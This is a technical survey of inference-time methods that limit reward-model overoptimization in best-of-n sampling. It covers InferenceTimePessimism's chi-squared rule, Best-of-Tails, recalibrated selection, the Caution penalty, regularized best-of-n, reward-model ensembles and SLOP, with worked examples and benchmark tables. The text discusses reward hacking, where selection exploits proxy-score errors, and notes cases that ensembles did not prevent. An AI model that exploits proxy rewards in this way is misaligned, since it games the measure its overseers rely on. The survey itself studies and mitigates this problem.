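In general, a selection rule's proxy reward can exceed its true reward by at most ε√C, where C is the coverage (the average probability ratio) computed for the rule itself. In the example, C is 2,500, so the limit is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which equals the actual gap.

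The chi-squared divergence is this same quantity in another form:

D = (C − 1)/2.

D is also half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the reference model's answers. In the example, D is about 1,250, while the KL divergence is only 3.9 nats. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so it stays small even for a policy that returns one answer 5,000 times as often as the reference model does.

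### The weights that the penalty produces

The chi-squared objective is to maximize

expected proxy reward − βD,

where β, the regularization strength, sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Let w be the factor by which the policy multiplies an answer's reference probability, and s the answer's score. Raising w slightly gains s and costs β(w − 1), per unit of reference probability. At the optimum, s − β(w − 1) must be the same for every answer that the policy can return, since otherwise shifting probability between two answers would help. Rearranging gives

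w = max(0, (s − τ)/β).

The threshold τ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The policy never returns answers that score below τ. Above τ, an answer's weight rises linearly with its score, whereas under the exponential tilt each equal increase in score multiplies the weight by the same factor.

A small β makes the policy greedy, and a large β keeps it close to the reference model.

### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

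Huang and colleagues call their algorithm InferenceTimePessimism. It needs only sampled answers, their scores, and the maximum possible score, R. The minimum possible score is 0.

1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the τ for which the average of max(0, (s − τ)/β) over these answers is 1.
3. Draw a second set of N answers and go through them in order. Accept each with probability max(0, s − τ)/(R − τ), capped at 1.
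4. Return the first answer that passes.
5. If none passes, return one more ordinary draw.

Steps 3 and 4 are rejection sampling in the statistical sense. They turn draws from one distribution into draws from another by keeping each draw with the right probability. The cap takes effect only if a score exceeds the assumed R.

Computing the threshold takes one sort and one pass through the scores. In the experiments, the team reused the first N answers in step 3 and returned the highest-scoring one if none was accepted.

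### Five scores by hand

Suppose a pool has scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.9, with R = 1 and β = 0.1. The amounts by which scores exceed τ must add up to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the average weight to be 1.

The five scores add up to 2.75, so if they were all above τ, τ would be (2.75 − 0.5)/5 = 0.45. But 0.2 is below 0.45, so they can't all be above τ. Dropping 0.2 gives τ = (2.55 − 0.5)/4 = 0.5125, which is still above the next score, 0.4. Dropping 0.4 as well gives τ = (2.15 − 0.5)/3 = 0.55, and all three remaining scores are above that.

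| Score | Excess over 0.55 | Weight w | Target probability | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 20% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 70% | 78% |

Each answer's acceptance probability is its excess divided by 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. If the algorithm reuses these five answers in random order, it accepts none of them with probability 0.89 × 0.78 × 0.22, or about 15%. With the fallback used in the team's experiments, the algorithm returns the top answer about 81% of the time overall, well above the 70% target. This distortion shrinks as N grows because failures to accept an answer become rare.

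The value of β determines which answers get positive weight. At β = 0.05 or less, the target puts all the probability on the top answer, as best-of-5 would. At β = 0.35, the threshold falls to 0.2 and the top answer's share to 40%. At β = 1, the threshold is −0.45, all five answers have positive weight, and the top answer's share is 27%, not far above the 20% it would get from a random pick.

### The regret bound

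The guarantee compares the algorithm with any chosen comparison policy whose coverage number is C. For large enough N, its regret is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The short proof for the exact target distribution shows where each term comes from. We write C_β for the target's own coverage number.

- The target maximizes proxy reward minus the penalty, so its proxy reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most β(C − C_β)/2.
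- The scorer may underrate the comparison policy's answers by up to ε√C.
- It may overrate the target's answers by up to ε√C_β, which is never more than βC_β/2 + ε²/(2β).

Adding these bounds cancels C_β and gives a regret of at most ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β). The cancellation depends on using a chi-squared penalty, because that penalty offsets the harm that drifting can cause.

The first term is the loss from the scorer's errors and does not depend on β. The second is the loss from regularization, since a large β keeps the policy from choosing good answers that the reference model rarely writes. The third is the remaining risk from overrated answers, which grows as β shrinks. The last two are equal at β = ε/√C, where the bound becomes 2ε√C. In the worst case, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, and best-of-n cannot match it in general, even with the best n.

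The required N is of the order of

(R/β) log(R/(βε)).

Suppose R = 1, ε = 0.02 and C = 4. Then the best β is 0.01, the regret is at most 0.08, and N must be about 850 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. With β = ε/√C, the required N grows like R√C/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor.

A user rarely knows ε or C, and C also depends on the choice of comparison policy. The formula therefore explains the trade-off but does not replace tuning β on labels.

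### What happens as N grows

In best-of-n, the sample count determines both the compute used and the strength of selection. InferenceTimePessimism separates the two by using a target distribution that depends on β and not on N. Drawing more candidates therefore only makes the estimate of τ more accurate and reduces the chance that no candidate is accepted.

No answer's weight can exceed (R − τ)/β, which is at most 1 + R/β. On average, the algorithm accepts one in every (R − τ)/β candidates. In the worst case at β = 0.01 and R = 1, it accepts one in 101, and the chance that it accepts none of 850 candidates is about 0.02%. The regret bound therefore holds for every N above the required minimum, a property Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonic.

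The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the name implies. According to a footnote, performance may still decline with N if it starts better than the bound, although it will not drop below the bound.

The running example shows how this can happen. Let the score be the quantile u, set β = 0.001, and suppose the user knows the exact threshold, 0.955. With very few candidates, the algorithm usually falls back on an ordinary draw, whose expected true reward is 0.475. The average true reward falls to 0.436 with 10 candidates and 0.303 with 100, and approaches 0.283 in the limit. It falls because the target distribution lies entirely within the misleading top 5%, and the algorithm approximates that distribution more closely as candidates are added. This is consistent with the theorem, because at such a small β the third term is far above 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

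### Comparison with the exponential tilt

If the objective uses KL divergence instead of chi-squared divergence, the optimum is the exponential tilt with λ = 1/β. Rejection sampling can also produce this distribution by accepting each candidate with probability exp((s − R)/β). If nearly all answers score 0, this takes about exp(R/β) draws. At R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 485 million draws, compared with at most 21 for the chi-squared rule.

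That is a worst case. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as quantiles are, sampling from the tilt at β = 0.05 takes only about 20 draws. Soft best-of-n avoids rejection, but it also needs a large pool of samples when high scores are rare.

The two targets give those rare high scorers very different probabilities. Suppose the earlier scorer, which gives a score of 1 to one answer in 10,000, gives every other answer 0. At β = 0.1, the tilt returns the rare answer 69% of the time, and the chi-squared rule returns it 0.11% of the time. The chi-squared penalty therefore protects against a wrong score, but it also means the rule almost never returns the rare answer when that answer really is excellent.

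### The running example

With quantile scores and unlimited candidates, the threshold is 1 − √(2β) for β up to 0.5. Writing a for √(2β), the expected true reward in the running example is

1 − a/3 − 1/(20a) + 1/(1200a²)

for β between 0.00125 and 0.5.

| β | Threshold | Chance that the selected answer is in the top 5% | True reward with unlimited candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.859 | 58% | 0.641 |
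| 0.02 | 0.800 | 44% | 0.704 |
| 0.05 | 0.684 | 29% | 0.745 |
| 0.068 | 0.631 | 25% | 0.748 |
| 0.1 | 0.553 | 21% | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 0.368 | 15% | 0.712 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 0.618 |

The chi-squared rule peaks at 0.748, compared with 0.719 for best-of-6 and 0.702 for the best exponential tilt. All three rules return an answer from the misleading top 5% about equally often (25% to 30% of the time). The chi-squared rule does better mainly because it never returns an answer from the bottom 63% of the ranking. It beats best-of-6 for any β from 0.03 to 0.17.

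The guarantee is far weaker than this result. In the running example, ε is 0.129. With best-of-6 as the comparison policy, C is 3.27 and the formula gives a best β of 0.071, very close to the true optimum. But the bound allows a regret of up to 0.467, so it guarantees a true reward of only 0.252.

One example cannot rank the methods in general, but with quantile scores there is a reason for the chi-squared rule to come out ahead. The rule is equivalent to drawing two random answers from above τ and keeping the higher-scoring one. Best-of-n with three or more candidates does the same, except that its threshold is random, set by the third-highest candidate. Its true reward is therefore an average over thresholds, which cannot exceed the true reward at the best fixed threshold. By the same reasoning, the even simpler rule of returning a random answer from the top 22% of the ranking does better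 than both, with a true reward of 0.776. These comparisons assume enough samples to locate the quantiles exactly and enough labels to tune the setting.

InferenceTimePessimism uses raw scores, and with raw scores best-of-n can do better instead. Suppose half of the answers score 0 and are wrong, 49% score 0.1 and are right, and 1% score 1 and are wrong. Best-of-6 returns a right answer 93% of the time. The chi-squared rule does so at most 83% of the time, at β = 0.059, because it then gives each wrong answer that scores 1 ten times the weight of a right answer.

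### Experiments on math and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU (about 100 in each subject), and 512 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They generated about 20,000 answers to each prompt and drew smaller pools from them 50 times per setting. They scored the answers with four reward models (OASST, Gemma-RM, Llama-RM and ARMO-RM, in increasing order of size).

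In the main comparison, both methods had N = 8,192 candidates available. The next table gives the results for Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer, so a 10% lift would raise accuracy from 50% to 55%.

| Reward model | GSM8K: pessimism | GSM8K: best-of-n | MMLU: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-n | MATH: pessimism | MATH: best-of-n |
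|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.87% | −5.61% | −0.71% | −5.61% | +3.41% | +3.32% |
| Gemma-RM | +5.61% | +4.10% | +14.29% | +7.57% | +18.36% | +15.36% |
| Llama-RM | +12.03% | +12.12% | +24.48% | +25.41% | +41.47% | +41.74% |
| ARMO-RM | +12.44% | +13.12% | +21.12% | +16.20% | +26.72% | +21.72% |

On GSM8K, best-of-n lost accuracy with OASST, the weakest scorer, and the chi-squared rule avoided the loss. Best-of-n did slightly better than the chi-squared rule with ARMO-RM, the strongest scorer. The standard errors are about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU, so many of the differences in the table could be noise.

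The team ran the same comparison for three other answering models, for 44 comparisons in all. The chi-squared rule had the higher average in 28 and tied in one. It was ahead in 20 of 22 comparisons with OASST and Gemma-RM, but in only 8 of 22 with the two larger scorers. Some gaps in each direction were well outside the error. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the chi-squared rule's lift was +4% against −12% with OASST, and +53% against +64% with ARMO-RM.

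This last result seems odd because the rule becomes best-of-n when β is small enough. It probably arose because the team's search did not include values of β that small. With ARMO-RM, wrong answers seldom reached the highest scores on the one GSM8K prompt the team plotted, so the caution may have been unnecessary there.

The comparison also favors the chi-squared rule because the team reported the best β but left N at 8,192 for best-of-n. This is a fair test of drawing far too many candidates, but it does not show how a tuned best-of-n would have performed. Huang and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly when n is well chosen.

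They expected this from their theory because each answer in these tests is either right or wrong. If 20% of the reference model's answers are correct and the comparison policy picks at random among those, the probability ratio is 5 for every correct answer. The guarantee for best-of-n depends on the largest ratio instead of the average. Here the two are equal, so a tuned best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible bound. Graded tasks, such as judging whole proofs, could separate the methods more clearly. The team tested open-ended prompts only once, using 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and the results were too noisy to distinguish the two methods.

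In other runs, accuracy under the chi-squared rule stayed nearly level or rose as N increased. With Mistral-7B, accuracy fell less than under best-of-n across a range of β, but avoiding the decline entirely usually took tuning. Small values of β produced a dip at low N. The team attributes this dip to the fallback, since the algorithm returns the top-scoring response when it accepts none, just as best-of-n would.

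### If win rate is the goal

Adam Block, who helped develop InferenceTimePessimism, later took a more favorable view of best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) write that in the earlier experiments, a tuned best-of-n was usually either more accurate than the chi-squared rule or needed fewer samples.

They also question the use of expected true reward, because when people or models judge answers in pairs, a developer observes only which answer wins, never a true reward. They instead measure a policy by its win rate against a fresh answer from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. Rescaling the scores leaves this error unchanged, but it changes the root-mean-square error and the β that the chi-squared rule needs.

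Under these definitions, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. Its performance still declines when n is too large, so they propose instead penalizing any probability that a policy gives to an answer beyond M times its reference probability. They prove that this version is also optimal and does not deteriorate as N grows, and that the chi-squared rule can have arbitrarily worse win-rate regret.

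This is consistent with the earlier theorem, because a small pairwise error can still come with a large regret in expected true reward. When a disastrous answer is ranked at the top, it lowers the win rate by only one lost comparison, however bad it is. Win rate may be the right measure for a chatbot judged on preference ratings, but it is a poor one if a rare bad answer can do serious damage.

### Best-of-Tails

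Using one β for every prompt applies the same rule whether high scores are common or rare. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead adjusts the rule to each prompt's scores, moving between the exponential weights of soft selection, which it calls optimistic, and linear weights, which it calls pessimistic.

They first scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then estimate how densely they crowd toward 1. The estimate, κ, comes from the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. It takes the K highest scores, with K near √N, and averages

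log[(1 − next score below these K) / (1 − score)].

In the pool of five, K is 2 and the next score is 0.6. The two terms are log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 and log(0.4/0.35) = 0.13, so κ, their mean, is 0.76. A large κ means that many answers score close to the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail.

Next they set

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is usually the median κ over all prompts. Each candidate gets the weight

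[1 + (α − 1)s/β]^(1/(α − 1)),

and the method picks one at random in proportion to these weights. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(s/β). At α = 2 it is 1 + s/β. The family comes from the Tsallis divergence, a penalty that turns into KL divergence at α = 1 and into the chi-squared divergence at α = 2.

The pessimistic end of *Best-of-Tails* has no threshold, so it differs from the rule that InferenceTimePessimism uses. The exact optimum adds a constant to every score so that the probabilities sum to 1, whereas *Best-of-Tails* rescales the weights. The two operations are equivalent for exponential weights but not for linear ones. The comparison below gives the chance of returning the top answer in the pool of five at β = 0.1.

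| Rule | Chance of returning the top answer |
|---|---|
| Exponential weights (α near 1) | 88% |
| Chi-squared rule with its threshold | 70% |
| *Best-of-Tails*, κ₀ = 0.1 (α = 1.88) | 32% |
| Linear weights without a threshold (α = 2) | 31% |

Without a threshold, even a tiny β only makes the weights proportional to the scores. With quantile scores and unlimited candidates, this gives exactly the best-of-2 distribution, which gets 0.618 in the running example, compared with 0.748 for the chi-squared rule. At α = 1.5, the limit is best-of-3, which gets 0.677.

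### What supports the choice of α

The theory behind *Best-of-Tails* is weaker than a regret guarantee. Hsu and colleagues derive an upper bound on regret, keep the parts that depend on the selection rule, and assume a particular formula for the distribution of scores near the maximum. They then approximate the result for very large and very small κ and conclude that α should be near 2 for heavy tails and near 1 for light tails. They describe their formula for intermediate values as a heuristic.

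Their conclusion for heavy tails also depends on how accurate the scorer is. In their approximation with many candidates, exponential weights have the lower of the two bounds when the reward-model error is below about 0.018 at β = 0.1, or below about 0.63 at β = 1. A user cannot determine that error from the scores. In the running example, the scores would look the same if the scorer ranked every answer perfectly, so the method would choose the same α in both cases, although only the imperfect scorer calls for caution.

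The experiments used GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three answering models and the same four scorers, plus 805 open-ended AlpacaFarm prompts. For the questions with answer keys, the team drew pools of up to 1,024 candidates from 4,096 stored answers per prompt and averaged ten trials. Best-of-n and soft selection often gained accuracy and then lost it as N grew, and the linear rule stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* peaked higher than the linear rule and avoided the later decline seen with best-of-n and soft selection. It beat all the alternatives for Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on MATH, but only matched best-of-n for Llama-3-3B with Llama-RM on MMLU.

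The paper graphs these results but does not state the size of the gains. If the baseline followed the paper's formula, its early plateau may come from the missing threshold, and the comparison is weak evidence about InferenceTimePessimism as first proposed.

The method also needs a fairly large pool of candidates. The standard error of κ is roughly κ/√K, which is 18% of κ with 1,024 candidates and 38% with 50. Hsu and colleagues warn that α can be noisy below about 50 candidates, and that the estimate can be misleading when the scores form several separate clusters. Judging whether the top scores are reliable requires information beyond the scores themselves. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) looks for it in the reward model's internal features and lowers individual scores before selection.

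## Correcting or penalizing the scores before selection

A user can also keep best-of-n's selection rule and change the score. The corrected score might subtract a penalty for unusual answers, combine several reward models, or use labels that show where the original score is wrong.

If the correction depends only on the prompt and the answer, the method is still best-of-n with a different proxy. Each answer gets a new proxy quantile, and the formula for f(n) applies to average true reward along the new ranking. The correction removes the decline only if average true reward no longer falls near the top of that ranking. If the correction only shrinks the region where it falls, the peak moves to a larger n, and true reward still declines after that peak.

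### Recalibrated selection

A user with a calibration set can estimate r(u), the average true reward at each proxy quantile u, and return the candidate with the highest estimate instead of the highest u. Suppose three candidates in the running example have quantiles 0.70, 0.93 and 0.99. Best-of-3 returns the candidate at 0.99, whose true reward is 0.19. Selecting by estimated r(u) returns the one at 0.93, whose true reward is also 0.93.

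If the user knows r(u) exactly, the expected result is easy to calculate. True reward is at most t for quantiles up to t and for the top t/19 of the ranking. Together these make up a share t/0.95 of all answers, so true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 0.95, and the highest of n values averages

0.95 × n/(n+1).

| n | Best-of-n | Recalibrated selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 6 | 0.719 | 0.814 |
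| 16 | 0.626 | 0.894 |
| 64 | 0.281 | 0.935 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.949 |

Five candidates already give 0.792. The best chi-squared rule gets 0.748 with unlimited candidates, because it still gives the most weight to the highest-ranked candidates.

If candidates are selected by the exact curve r(u), average true reward cannot decline as n grows, whatever the scorer, because an extra candidate can never lower the highest r(u) in the pool. No rule that sees only the proxy quantiles can do better on average. Ordinary calibration methods do not prevent the decline if they fit a curve that can only rise, because such a curve leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so the fitted curve must also be able to fall.

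In practice the user has only an estimate of the curve, and it is safer to place the peak too low than too high. Suppose the user's curve has the right shape but puts the peak at 0.97 instead of 0.95. True reward then reaches about 0.84 near n = 16, drops to 0.72 at n = 100 and approaches 0.57 as n grows, so the correction no longer prevents the decline. A curve that puts the peak at 0.93 does far less harm, because true reward then approaches 0.93.

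The shortage of labels near the top of the ranking is a problem here too, because the curve turns there. With 1,000 labeled answers to a prompt, the estimate for each 1% slice uses only 10. As n grows, selection converges on the slice with the highest estimate, so the winner's curse applies to slices instead of answers. Using wider slices or fitting a smooth curve reduces the noise, and the user can exclude any part of the ranking that has too few labels to judge.

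The user also needs each candidate's quantile but can't determine it from a small pool. The top answer of six could easily be at the 0.85 or the 0.97 quantile. Scoring extra unlabeled answers to the same prompt solves this but requires more sampling. Without these extra answers, the user can choose by rank within the pool. With 100 candidates in the running example, the best choice is the ninth from the top, which gives 0.901, compared with 0.941 when the quantiles are known.

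A harder problem is that r(u) differs between prompts, and labels for a new prompt are normally unavailable, so a user would apply one pooled curve to all prompts. In the earlier mixture, where the scorer misleads on 10% of prompts and is perfect on the rest, the pooled curve peaks at 0.95. True reward under recalibrated selection approaches 0.95 on both kinds of prompt, which beats the 0.919 of the best fixed n. But if the scorer misleads on fewer than 5% of prompts, the pooled curve never declines, so recalibrated selection becomes best-of-n and true reward on the misleading prompts still falls to 0. If half the prompts follow the running example and half follow its mirror image, the pooled curve is flat at 0.5 and is no help in selecting a response, although separate curves would allow a true reward of 0.95 on the first half and 1 on the second.

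### Caution: penalizing unfamiliar answers

A penalty that needs no true-reward labels would avoid some of these problems. Zhuohao Yu, Steven Wu and Adam Block presented one in *From Curiosity to Caution* (ICLR 2026). They assume that reward models fail mostly on answers unlike their training data. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used "curiosity", which rewards an agent for reaching states that a small network predicts badly. Caution instead penalizes answers that such a network predicts badly.

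1. Run typical answers through the reward model and record its internal features, meaning the activations at an intermediate layer.
2. Train a separate, smaller network to predict those features from the prompt and answer.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the candidate's score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

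The typical answers came from the reference model itself, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on up to 5,000 training examples from GSM8K. Scoring a candidate costs roughly one more pass through a reward model. Yu, Wu and Block put scores and errors on the same scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their formula is score − w × error, but in their tests w = 1 means ranking by the error alone, which implies a weighted average:

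(1 − w) × score − w × error.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first among 1,000 candidates. Caution moved that solution to 996th and, on another problem, raised a short, correct one from 976th to first.

The main tests used the OASST reward model and sample counts from 1 to 512. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, so the MATH-500 competition problems and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard tested it on unfamiliar prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

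| Task | Reward model alone: peak | At n = 512 | Score and penalty: peak | At n = 512 | Penalty alone: peak | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Yu, Wu and Block write that accuracy on GSM8K improved monotonically with n, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak. It fell 2.3 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on BigBench-Hard. Part of each drop could be chance, because the peak is the highest of ten noisy values, but 7.5 points is far too much to be chance alone. Caution greatly reduced the decline in these tests but did not remove it.

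On the two harder benchmarks, using the penalty alone to select the most familiar-looking answer did better than combining the penalty with the reward model.

Some of the gain may also come from better formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and according to the appendix, the penalty filters out badly formatted answers, many of which contain the right number. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, where many tasks offer only a few options, suggests that the reward model was selecting answers that failed on format. A simple format check might recover part of the gain, but the published comparisons don't include one.

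Further tests on GSM8K support the design. Accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% at w = 0 to 81.0% at w = 0.8, and was 79.8% at w = 1. Accuracy never exceeded 74.9% when the features came from a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model. The full-size predictors had about half the prediction error of the lightweight ones but led to lower accuracy after selection, because they could also reproduce the features of unusual answers and so were worse at detecting them.

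#### What the theorem covers

The accompanying theorem compares caution with best-of-n in a simplified model. Answers are normally distributed random vectors, and true reward is a linear function of some of their directions. The proxy matches true reward on those directions but also depends on others that don't affect true reward.

In this setting, best-of-n obtains a fixed fraction of the highest true reward in the pool:

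1/√(1 + v),

where v is the variance that irrelevant directions add to the proxy, divided by the variance of true reward. If v = 1, the fraction is 71%. With true reward measured in standard deviations, best-of-n then gets 1.09 at n = 10 and 1.77 at n = 100. Caution's shortfall stays below a fixed limit as n grows, while the best available true reward keeps rising, so its fraction approaches 100%.

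Plain best-of-n never declines in this model, so the theorem cannot show that caution prevents a decline. The theorem also assumes that the predictor was trained only on answers with no irrelevant component, although the reference model produces answers with one all the time. In the experiments, by contrast, the training answers came straight from the reference model. In a paper from the same year, Sriraman and Block call the chi-squared rule the only earlier algorithm with provably monotone performance.

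#### The charge against chi-squared regularization

Yu, Wu and Block call the chi-squared rule "overly conservative" in practice because it limits rare answers whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. This fits the earlier finding that the rule tended to do worse than best-of-n when the reward model was strong. Caution can return a rare answer every time it appears, if the answer's features look ordinary. In a chart for GSM8K, caution held up better at large n than the chi-squared rule, soft selection and best-of-Poisson, and adding it to any of the three gave similar stability. Caution gives better results when reward-model errors occur mainly on unfamiliar answers, but it has no regret guarantee comparable to the chi-squared rule's and so lacks that worst-case protection.

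Caution goes wrong when the good answers are unfamiliar. Suppose the reference model usually makes the same mistake on a hard problem, and a rare candidate solves it by an unusual method. The mistake has a score of 1 and an error of 0, and the rare answer has a score of 2 and an error of 2.5. Any w above 0.29 makes caution return the mistake, and the best values on GSM8K were 0.6 to 0.8. An unfamiliar prompt alone does less harm, because a penalty that is the same for every candidate doesn't change their ranking. Caution can also fail to reject a wrong answer of a kind that the reference model often writes. The predictor has learned the features of such answers, so the penalty is too small to offset the inflated score.

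### Regularized best-of-n

Caution compares a candidate with answers to other prompts. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, compare it with the other candidates in its own pool. Their method returns the answer with the highest

score + b × average similarity to the answers in the pool.

A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. At b = 0, the rule is the same as best-of-n. When b is very large, the rule returns the most central answer regardless of its score, a method known as minimum Bayes risk decoding.

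Suppose a pool has three similar answers and one outlier. Cosine similarity is 0.8 between any two of the similar answers and 0.3 between each of them and the outlier. Counting each answer's similarity of 1 to itself, the average is 0.725 for each similar answer and 0.475 for the outlier. If the outlier scores 0.7 and the best of the others scores 0.6, the outlier wins only when b, the weight on average similarity, is below 0.4.

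The similarity term amounts to a penalty on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In this case, the distance is the average distance from the sampled answers to the selected one. Rewording an answer barely changes this distance but can greatly change the answer's probability. For one prompt about Broadway actors, the negative log-probabilities of 128 sampled answers ranged from 627 to 5,870.

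#### Choosing the weight

Jinnai and colleagues chose the weight b with 1,000 development prompts, using another reward model, Eurus, as the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 20, largely because reward models use different units. With the OASST reward model, they chose 20 on all three datasets, which was the largest value they tried, so the best b may have been higher. About 10 development prompts were enough to find a value of b close to the best one and to outperform best-of-n.

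Comparing every pair of answers takes about n²/2 comparisons. They list this computing time as a limitation, and Yu, Wu and Block call the method impractical because of it. With cosine similarity, however, the work grows only in proportion to n, because an answer's average similarity to the pool equals the dot product of its unit-length embedding with the average of the pool's unit-length embeddings.

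#### Results

Graphs of the Eurus score show that the method beat best-of-n in most settings in tests with up to 128 candidates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for 128 candidates. The next table shows how often each method beat best-of-n on 1,000 prompts from a harmlessness dataset, with ties counted as half a win. Rank correlation measures how well the proxy agrees with Eurus.

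| Proxy | Rank correlation | Random answer | Most central answer | Regularized best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 50.7% | 57.1% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 40.8% | 52.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 14.8% | 49.9% |

The large gains come from proxies so poor that a random answer roughly matched or beat best-of-n. With the best proxy, the penalty made no difference. On the other two datasets, win rates were between 49.0% and 52.5%, with a standard error of up to 1.6 points for about 1,000 prompts.

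Ichihara and colleagues also tested a version that replaces similarity with the answer's log-probability. It won as little as 13.9% of comparisons and never more than half. Tuning picked the smallest available weight, 0.0001, in all 15 settings, which suggests that the penalty did harm. When log-probabilities are as widely spread as in the Broadway example, even that weight can shift scores by 0.5. Language models also give shorter answers higher probabilities, so the penalty favors short answers. A third version penalizes short answers by subtracting b divided by the length. It won between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons, about as well as the version with embeddings. That may partly reflect a bias toward long answers in the Eurus model that judged them.

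Ichihara and colleagues prove that randomized versions of these rules are optimal against the worst proxy error in a specified set. For the log-probability version, the set limits errors on answers that the reference model often writes. For the Wasserstein version, similar answers must have similar errors. The theorems don't cover the rules that return a single top-scoring answer, or how performance changes with n. In 10 of 15 settings, the randomized log-probability version did worse against best-of-n than a random answer did. The team suggests that one reason for its results is that real errors may fall outside the set, where the theorems offer little protection. For regularized best-of-n, no proof rules out a decline, and the tests show a benefit mainly with weak proxies.

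### Ensembles of reward models

Lowering doubtful scores is an older idea than these methods. An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models give one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and another answer 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum, so a user who distrusts disagreement would choose the second. If all three models give the first answer 0.9, all these rules choose it, even if it is wrong.

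In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used synthetic preference labels and argued that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking. Later that year, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data and reached a more guarded conclusion, examining several real cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent.

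The reward models in an ensemble can share their pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and differ only in their later training on preferences, or they can differ in pretraining too. When the models share pretraining, their disagreement can reveal uncertainty caused by a limited number of preference pairs, but it cannot reveal errors in the representations they all inherited. Even with separate pretraining, human preference data can give every model the same bias, such as favoring a certain style.

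Training several complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers looked for versions that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that attach several small output layers to one shared network, ensembles that add a small set of trainable weights for each member, and single models made by averaging the parameters of several. Sharing more of the network reduces compute but tends to make the members' errors more alike.

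In tests, ensembles of reward models reduce the decline in true reward, but no proof shows that they eliminate it. If every member scores a few bad answers too highly, a larger n makes it more likely that the samples include one of those answers, so the ensemble only delays the decline caused by those errors.

### SLOP: a weighted pool of experts

An average gives every reward model the same weight, even if some are poor or nearly duplicate one another. Wang and colleagues instead fit the weights to labeled answers. They call the result SLOP, for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. Its experts can be reward models, which contribute their scores, or language models, which contribute the log-probability they assign to an answer. With expert scores s_1 to s_m and weights ω_1 to ω_m, a candidate's corrected score is

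ω_1 s_1 + … + ω_m s_m − s_1.

Expert 1 is the reference model. The formula subtracts its log-probability once because the candidates already come from that model. Setting ω_1 = 1 therefore leaves its influence unchanged. The user can then apply soft selection to the corrected scores or return the top candidate.

A weighted sum can reorder answers in fewer ways than a recalibrated curve can. With one proxy and top-candidate selection, a positive weight keeps the whole ranking and a negative weight reverses it. Neither fixes the running example, where only the top 5% is out of order. SLOP can help there only if another expert gives those answers low scores.

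#### Tests on GSM8K

Wang and colleagues pooled four small language models and let each in turn supply up to 200 candidates per question. Instead of a trained reward model, they used each expert's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) as its score. They fitted the weights on 200 GSM8K questions with known answers and tested on 1,119 others. The table gives average accuracy over pool sizes from 20 to 200. The best-of-n column uses whichever single expert, or unweighted sum of the experts' scores, did best.

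| Model that supplies the candidates | One random answer | Best-of-n | SLOP, soft selection | SLOP, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
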